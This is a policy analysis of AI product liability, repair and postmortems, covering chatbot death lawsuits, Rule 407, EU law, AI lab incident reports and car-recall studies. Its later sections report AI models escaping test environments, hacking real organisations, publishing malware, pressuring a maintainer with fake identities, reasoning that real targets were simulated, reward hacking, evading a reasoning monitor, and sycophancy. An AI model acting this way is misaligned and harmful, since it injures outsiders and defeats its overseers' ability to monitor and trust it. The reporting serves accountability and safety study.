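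Government pressure has sometimes slowed a release. In late June 2026 OpenAI announced that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to allow for safety evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A staggered release limits how many people a fault can reach while evaluators work. If governments made these evaluation periods mandatory, a company that learned to patch faster could no longer shorten its testing in response.

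## Do repairs take the place of liability? Chatbot deaths and product law

A patch does not cancel the legal claim of someone whom the old version hurt, but in a US federal court the jury may never hear about the patch. Rule 407, as given in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers later measures that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur". An injured person cannot use such a measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The court may admit it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that.

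### Why the jury may not hear about a repair

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it, which Crushendo, a study aid for law students, reproduces in part. The first is that a repair is not really an admission of fault, since people also make things safer after accidents that nobody could have prevented. The second is practical, and The Evidence Code, a trial lawyer's guide, describes it as encouraging safety improvements without penalising the repair.

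Suppose a chatbot company adds alerts for parents in September, after a teenager's death in June. In federal court, the family cannot use the alerts to prove that the June version was defective. But if an engineer testifies that alerts were technically impossible in June, the family can tell the jury about the ones added in September. The company can usually avoid this by conceding that alerts were possible in June.

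Whether a repair can be used as evidence also depends on the date of the injury. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* explains that a 1997 amendment to the federal rule left measures taken before the injury outside the exclusion. A second teenager hurt in November could therefore cite the September alerts as evidence that the company already knew of the danger. Because an update to a product with millions of users will come after some injuries and before others, the same patch may be admissible in one family's case and excluded from another's.

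The 1997 amendment also extended the rule to product liability claims, which Richardson criticised in *The Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 407*. The main argument against the extension comes from Ault v. International Harvester (1974), in which California's Supreme Court reasoned that a company selling thousands of copies of a dangerous product will repair it even if juries can hear about the repair, because leaving it alone would invite many more lawsuits. California therefore lets juries hear about later repairs in strict liability cases, where the injured person does not have to prove negligence. By contrast, Stephenson, in *Alone and Out of Excuses*, criticised a federal appeals court for refusing to apply Rule 407 to product cases.

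California's approach matters because most of the ChatGPT death suits are in its state courts. Jurors there may have to decide whether a design's risks outweighed its benefits, and a later patch can help show that a safer design was possible. The 1974 argument also seems to fit chatbots well, since their makers can repair every copy cheaply and have millions of users who might otherwise sue.

Rule 407 protects a repair better than it protects the investigation behind it. Courts disagree about what counts as a remedial measure, and many have held that an internal investigation does not, because finding a cause does not by itself make anyone safer. A company may keep a patch from the jury but have its frank written analysis of the problem read aloud at trial. In Texas, a maker's written notice telling a buyer about a defect can also help to prove the defect, according to Texas Evidence's *Rule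 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*. A recall letter could therefore become evidence against the company that sent it, whereas a silent update involves no letter. Both rules give companies a reason to fix the product and explain as little as possible, which is what critics of patching complain about.

### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and holds its maker liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, people harmed there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself.

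Under the directive, a maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a company releases a sound chatbot, and a later update makes it encourage users' delusions. The company is liable to someone the update injures. If researchers then report a different danger and the company does nothing, a user later hurt by that danger could base a claim on the missing patch. In economic models, software vendors patch later than is best for society, and this liability would make waiting more expensive.

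The directive also treats repairs as evidence. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety intervention, including one by the maker. This is almost the reverse of Rule 407. But the directive's preamble states that an intervention does not in itself create a presumption of defectiveness, and under Article 7 a product is not defective merely because a better version came later.

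The reform also helps injured people prove their claims, which EUbusiness lists among its aims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude this liability, which weakens the practice Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability."

The law's treatment of chatbots that were already on the market is less clear. The old rules still govern products sold before the deadline, but the preamble treats a product as new if it is substantially modified, including by an update. A large enough update might therefore bring an older chatbot under the new law, and courts will have to decide what counts as large enough. Until they do, the directive's effect on how companies patch can only be predicted.

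### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Garcia alleged that the app's maker, Character Technologies, had designed a dangerous product, failed to warn users and acted negligently.

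Within a day of the suit, the company announced safety measures, including a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line, changes to the models that served minors, and a notice after an hour of use. Garcia still pursued the case, and in May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

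The company made further changes while the case continued, and in late 2025 it barred minors from open-ended chat. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are confidential, so we can't compare the payment with the harm. No jury heard the company explain its choices, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. But the families got a settlement 15 months after the first safety changes, so those changes had not replaced liability.

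### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide in April 2025. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025).

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, reject the bug framing. Their *First Amended Complaint* says the death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and attributes it to deliberate design choices, listing ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users. The Raines claim strict liability and negligence, and seek both damages and an order requiring safeguards.

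Two of the lawyers' allegations concern updates that OpenAI made before Adam's death. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly instructed the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

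If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI weakened a protection using the same quick methods that companies use for repairs. The timing does not prove that the February change caused the rise, since a teenager in growing distress might have used the chatbot more anyway. One argument for the change is that a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. A court could examine how OpenAI weighed these risks. Even in federal court, Rule 407 would not exclude evidence of the changes, because they came before the injury.

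According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged that the safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said parental controls were coming. It introduced the controls at the end of September. In October it reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI set the standards and ran the tests.

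OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited a limit on liability in its terms of use, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

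The causation argument is serious, and it can be tested only against the full conversations. The misuse argument is weaker, because under product law makers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee. A company that built a system to flag self-harm had plainly foreseen that users would talk about it.

### The suits that followed

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. In December, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Fortune reported that the heirs alleged ChatGPT had intensified the son's "paranoid delusions" about her.

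On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits and halted them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16 to 48, whose families claimed wrongful death in the first eight cases.

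The son's estate filed a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to pause that case while the state courts dealt with the killing. Daily Journal (2026) reported that the judge refused on 13 April 2026 because the state proceedings might not resolve everything. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

Other suits concern people harmed by chatbot users rather than the users themselves. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT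 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

State governments then sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight other states on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They also point out that some of its guardrails are easy to get round. On this theory, announcing a repair can itself create liability, because parents may rely on a safeguard that does not work as the company described.

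On the same day, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported on 1 December that relatives, including his father, were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No jury seems to have decided any of the ChatGPT death cases by then.

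### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a car crash shows what can happen when such a case does reach a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

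In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元*, 2026). Tesla had updated Autopilot many times since the crash, including in the recall of December 2023. Rule 407 would ordinarily have stopped the victims from using that recall to prove a defect in the 2019 software. The recall gave Tesla no defence either, because the jury had to judge the car as it was when McGee drove it.

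The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. The 2023 update did not confine it to those highways, so the verdict concerned a design choice that years of patches had not changed.

Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. As of December 2026, the appeal seems to be undecided.

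### When a model acts on its own

McGee chose to take his eyes off the road, and OpenAI argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. A company can't blame the user in this way when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, harms an outsider without anyone asking it to. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over such acts. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly protected environment that July and hacked another company's platform. The groups allege that OpenAI took days to notice. They are seeking a court order rather than compensation, so the owners of the systems that agents attacked would receive no money if the groups won.

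*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a congressional discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer can argue that it took reasonable care and could not have predicted what an agent did. If the final text did not require proof of carelessness, that argument would fail, and patching the model after the incident would not change what the developer owed. The draft has one Republican backer and is far from becoming law.

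### Did lawsuits prompt the repairs?

| Case | Harm | Suit | Safety changes | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | February 2024 | October 2024 | Pop-up and other changes in October 2024; limits on minors in late 2025 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine | April 2025 | August 2025 | Post in August 2025; parental controls in September | No trial yet |
| Benavides | April 2019 | 2021 | Many updates, including the recall of December 2023 | Verdict under appeal |

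In both chatbot cases, the company announced changes within a day of the suit, though the deaths had occurred eight and four months earlier. The suits probably affected at least the timing of the announcements. This does not show that the suits caused the companies to develop the safeguards, because engineers can rarely design and test a safeguard in a day. The companies may have already been preparing the features and announced them when they needed the news. Press coverage and pressure from regulators came at the same time and could have had a similar effect.

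OpenAI denies that lawsuits drive its repairs. In November 2025 it promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". In a later post about both new safeguards and the coordinated suits, it introduced the suits with the word "Separately". Its rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o gives the denial some support, since the company acted within days and before any of these families had sued. But users had posted examples of that fault all over the internet, whereas Adam Raine's conversations were private until his parents' suit made them public. Lawsuits may therefore matter most for harms that outsiders cannot see.

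A suit can also make a repair harder to reverse. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Within about a week a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

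In the cases that reached court, patches did not replace liability, and no company won by pointing to a later fix. The critics' fear applies better to people harmed by a chatbot who never sue. They may have no record of the conversations, no lawyer willing to take the case, or no idea that others had the same experience. A patch may be the only response they get, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

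### Slow, uneven and bad for candour

Defenders of fast repair can fairly reply that lawsuits are a poor way to make products safer. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the Raines were still waiting for a trial 20 months after their son's death. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model he used, so a jury that eventually examines it will be judging a product little like the one teenagers are using.

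The results also depend on where people sue. Florida and the eight other states are pursuing similar claims in nine state courts, which may disagree. A family in a California state court may be able to tell the jury about a patch that a family in a nearby federal court cannot mention. Some plaintiffs settle privately, and others may wait years for a verdict that an appeals court then reduces.

The effect on candour is more worrying, because it could make products less safe. The Raines can cite 377 flagged messages, and the Tumbler Ridge families a flagged account, only because OpenAI was looking for danger. A company that never looked would have left less evidence of what it knew. If lawyers conclude that monitoring creates liability, they may advise companies to monitor less.

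Negligence law partly answers this, since liability also depends on what a careful company would have found. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information they would otherwise keep private. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that even a company that eventually wins may first have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. This is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a blog post is, because the plaintiff chooses the questions. But if the case settles, much of that material stays confidential, so engineers at other companies may learn nothing from it.

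Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by protecting honest investigation as Rule 407 protects repair. For example, a court might bar lawyers from using a company's written analysis to prove fault if the company had promptly given it to a regulator. The family could still obtain the underlying logs and test results and use them to prove its case, and engineers would have less reason to avoid writing down what they thought had gone wrong.

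## What AI laboratories learn from their own postmortems

AI laboratories sometimes publish written analyses of their own failures, even when no court has asked for them. Such a postmortem can help engineers avoid the same mistake, or it can close an embarrassing episode without changing much. Five questions help to tell the difference:

- Does the company name a cause beyond the technical one, such as a bad decision or a gap in its tests?
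- Does it record warnings that someone overruled?
- Does it change a rule about what it will release?
- Can outsiders check the account?
- Does it report later whether the change worked?

A company that identifies its bad decision and changes its release rules has begun what Argyris called double-loop learning. If outsiders can check its account, the process comes closer to what Bovens means by accountability. A later report on whether the company kept its promises matters because promises are easy to make just after a failure.

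### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In the shorter one, which accompanied the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job after one bad day may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic "yes" and regret quitting a month later. Willison called the shorter account "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one of 2 May.

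In the fuller account, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, in which the company runs a new model on prepared sets of questions. They also looked good in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings and behaviour. OpenAI conceded that neither check was designed to catch sycophancy.

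The A/B test was also weak because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among others, and the update had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the test because of that fault.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. So even if it had measured sycophancy, a bad score might not have stopped the release. Staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI had discouraged it in the published rules for its models. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that research played no part in launch decisions.

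The expert testers' misgivings were a vague warning. Some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users seemed to like it. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. Testers may often find something slightly off. OpenAI did not say how many harmless updates had drawn similar remarks, who made the decision, or why the launch could not wait another week. Those details would show whether the company misread its evidence or was in a hurry.

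OpenAI changed a release rule when it committed to blocking launches over such misgivings. It also promised an optional early trial for some users and notes on the known limitations of each update. Outsiders can check the notes, but they can't easily check whether OpenAI follows the blocking rule, because a canceled launch usually leaves no public trace.

Some of OpenAI's later work suggests that it retained the lesson. By 2026 it was replaying users' conversations to test new models before release, and it had paused internal use of one model after its tests missed failures. These actions are better evidence than a promise, but they do not show what OpenAI does when testers are uneasy about a model that users like, as happened in April 2025. The company could show this by publishing how often testers object to a launch and what it then decides.

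OpenAI had also investigated only what went wrong in one update. The rollback returned users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Adam Raine had died before the flattering update came out, and his parents' lawyers blame his death on design choices that included the model's tendency to agree with users. If they are right, the update worsened a fault that the earlier version already had.

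### Two postmortems on worse answers

Anthropic has published two postmortems about its Claude models' answers getting worse by accident. The second helps show whether the changes promised in the first worked.

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that deliver Claude to users intermittently lowered the quality of its answers. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September. Anthropic published its postmortem five days later.

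These faults were in conventional code, so engineers could find and correct them. This took a long time because Anthropic's tests had missed the decline and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, according to passages quoted by Willison. Users may reasonably accept slower repairs in return for that privacy. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary.

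In March and April 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten waits, then restored the old setting on 7 April after complaints. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later.

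Only the deletion was a bug in the ordinary sense. Anthropic attributed the reduced reasoning to a decision, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". Its account of how it found the problems is less encouraging. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems customers reported, although it had promised better tests seven months earlier. Staff often used a different version from the one customers had. Several weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction to write less, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop.

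This suggests that Anthropic had fixed three bugs but had not fully fixed its ability to notice the next one. It does not prove that the company broke its promise, since a test that catches faults in delivery might miss the effect of a new instruction. Anthropic's new promises are more specific. More staff will use the public version, every change to Claude Code's instructions will go through a broad set of tests for each model, and riskier changes will reach users gradually.

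Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) reported that these symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, though the postmortem did not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Programmers have records that make such an audit possible, but someone who confides in a chatbot is unlikely to compare this month's answers with last month's.

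Programmers notice bad answers and can switch to a competitor, so Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to learn. But flattery can please the people it harms, so a company has less reason to keep investigating once the complaints stop.

### Claude models that broke into real systems

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were much more serious. To measure a model's hacking ability, testers ask it to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. In three such exercises, Claude models reached the real internet and broke into real organisations' systems. In one, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access.

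Anthropic judged the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models do not act as intended. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described real systems as part of the exercise. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped once it recognised its target was real. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

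By September the laboratory had changed its diagnosis. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the evidence the models were shown. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Claude Mythos 5, which had published the harmful software, more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that mistaking the internet for a simulation was not the only reason it acted as it did.

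Anthropic now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It conceded that its July account had been too confident about the models' beliefs, because its only evidence for them was the models' own statements. July's most hopeful finding was that the newest model had stopped its attack in the real incident, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

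AECL made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it announced a repair for a failure it could not reproduce. Anthropic also published an explanation early, to disclose the incidents quickly, but then tested it and withdrew it within weeks.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing for an outside review. In August it was assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the incident in records that its search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It gave METR access to confidential information and staff for an initial eight weeks, and published the record of the Mythos 5 run so that others could examine it.

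Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, examines the causes in more detail. The company had been relying largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It also suspected that its training had contributed. Models learn partly from automated exercises that reward them for completing tasks, and a flawed exercise can reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing exercises faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises in use. In some cases automated monitors had flagged a flawed exercise, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

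To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training. The experiment shows that flawed exercises can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic's September analysis found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

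Anthropic paused outside partners' security tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. By default, partners must now cut off internet access, state what the model may and may not do, and monitor each run as it happens. The company conceded that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the behaviours involved. But its summary of the September findings does not give a score that would block a model's release. OpenAI's promise to block launches was at least a rule for withholding models, though outsiders cannot easily verify it.

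Anthropic also tested its fixes on the recorded incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%.

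### The UK AI Security Institute replays its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar failure in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

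AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their developers' security filters to measure what the models could do. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved, which was a cause beyond the technical one. AISI also found errors in the exercise that sometimes made it seem to have no permitted solution. But models also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so correcting the exercise would not have been enough. AISI now requires staff to justify any internet access and is introducing live monitoring.

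In October, AISI published an experiment on the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and observed how the model behaved under different conditions. They also asked it separately about the limits of the task. In the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

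AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not reduce the attacks, so that mistake probably does not explain them. Yet when researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that an attack in the same situation would harm real people. Better instructions alone would therefore probably not fix the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, so patching Mythos 5 alone would not solve it either.

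The study was unavoidably limited because its targets were simulated, and the statement that they were real may have had little effect on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any alarming test result.

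Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about the reason for the improvement. It may be due to better training, as Anthropic had already suggested in September, or to newer models recognising more often that they are being tested.

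Suppose an old model attacks in 80 of 100 replays. A new model recognises 60 of its 100 replays as tests and behaves well in all of them, but attacks in 30 of the other 40. The overall attack rate has fallen from 80% to 30%, but the new model still attacks 75% of the time when it does not recognise a test.

Recognising that a test is simulated could also make a new model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might attack less often if they believed their victims were real. A company can honestly report a large improvement after retraining before anyone knows how much of it will carry over to real use. In this case, readers learned of the uncertainty partly because an outside body had analysed the same incident.

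### Do carmakers learn from recalls?

A handful of postmortems can't show whether companies usually learn from failure. Car recalls provide decades of comparable records.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from involuntary ones. They studied all recalls by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999, and measured learning as a reduction in later involuntary recalls. A company that recalls its cars voluntarily may investigate the fault more willingly, while one acting under orders may become defensive. The study weighed this against the possibility that an order might prompt a complacent company to look harder. Haunschild and Rhee attribute the difference at least partly to shallower learning after involuntary recalls. The effect differed between generalist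 and specialist carmakers.

This measure has a weakness. A company that learns to announce recalls before the regulator acts will have fewer involuntary ones even if its cars are no safer. Companies that recall cars voluntarily may also have been better run to begin with.

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (2013), measured safety more directly. They followed 27 makes that accounted for about 95% of US passenger-car sales from 1995 to 2011, for a total of 459 yearly observations. They measured the size of each make's recalls in one year relative to its sales the year before. They looked at the problems new-car owners reported the next year, and at injuries and recalls the year after that. They studied changes within each make, which removed the effect of lasting differences between makes.

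Larger car recalls were followed by slightly fewer reported problems, injuries and later recalls. Kalaignanam and colleagues estimate the effect of increasing recall size by one standard deviation, which equals about four times a make's annual sales. For a brand with an average quality rating, owners then reported about 0.6 fewer problems per 100 new cars. Injuries from vehicle faults fell by 3.9 per million cars sold, from an average of 69.6 (about 6%), and the make had 0.27 fewer recalls, from an average of 7.3 (about 4%). The paper also gives larger figures, such as 6.7 fewer injuries, but its coefficients imply that these apply to a brand with a quality rating of zero.

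Some of the fall in injuries may come from the repairs. The reliability result is better evidence of learning, because it covers all of a make's new cars, including models the make had not recalled. But that result is based on problems of every kind that owners reported in the first 90 days, many of which had nothing to do with safety. A large recall can also bring bad publicity and closer attention from regulators, and the study can't fully separate their effects from those of the recall. A later study of food recalls, *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, describes earlier findings about learning from recalls as "mixed".

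Car brands with a good reputation learned less from recalls. After the same increase in recalls, problems per 100 cars fell by 0.77 for brands with low quality ratings and by 0.32 for those with high ones. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a company from blame and so weakens its motivation to improve. An AI laboratory known for candour about safety could become complacent in the same way, especially if people treat a frank postmortem as proof that the laboratory has dealt with the problem.

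### How far the car evidence applies

Haunschild and Rhee's finding applies to a system in which companies can act first but a regulator can compel them, so it is weak evidence for leaving AI laboratories to investigate themselves. A carmaker that recalls its cars voluntarily knows that NHTSA can order a recall if it does nothing, and it must file a report once it has decided that a safety defect exists. A laboratory that publishes a postmortem usually faces no such threat and can decide what to leave out.

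Recall researchers can also count the failures of every carmaker, whereas the public sees mainly the AI failures that laboratories choose to disclose. Publicity affects that choice. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that news coverage influences voluntary recalls for severe faults but not involuntary recalls. Anthropic searched its old security tests only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have known about them without that search.

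Recalls also usually cost more than fixes to AI systems. Kalaignanam and colleagues argue that large recalls get companies' attention, while managers may dismiss small ones as aberrations. In the years they studied, a recall usually meant paying for parts and workshop time. A laboratory can restore an old model or edit an instruction for almost nothing, so the repair itself gives managers little reason to look further. This supports the critics' claim that easy patching weakens learning, but only indirectly, because the study did not compare cheap recalls with expensive ones.

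More encouragingly for AI companies, car makes that shared parts, factories and designs across their models improved more after a recall, probably because they could apply a lesson to the whole range. An AI laboratory trains many models with the same methods and could spread a lesson even faster. But the second round of complaints Anthropic received about Claude shows that fixing particular bugs may not help with the next fault, even within one company.

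The car studies also had a measure that the companies did not control. The market-research firm J.D. Power asked owners of every make about problems with their new cars, year after year. Outside testers could similarly give each new AI model the same tests for sycophancy and reckless behaviour, plus new ones that its developers had not seen. If a laboratory's results improved on both sets of tests after a postmortem, its claim to have learned would be much stronger.

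## When failures lead to withdrawal, prohibition or redesign

Critics of patching predict that companies will repair products they should withdraw or redesign. If they are right, incident records should contain many repairs and few withdrawals. Two studies published in 2025 each examined about a thousand AI incidents. Withdrawals were rare in the one that counted them, but reported repairs were also rare.

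### Counting the responses

*What Comes After Harm*, by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, studied 1,060 incidents that volunteers had recorded before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures and controversies. The researchers identified ten kinds of response in a sample of 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to look for each kind across the whole collection.

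| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design or development | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| New law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
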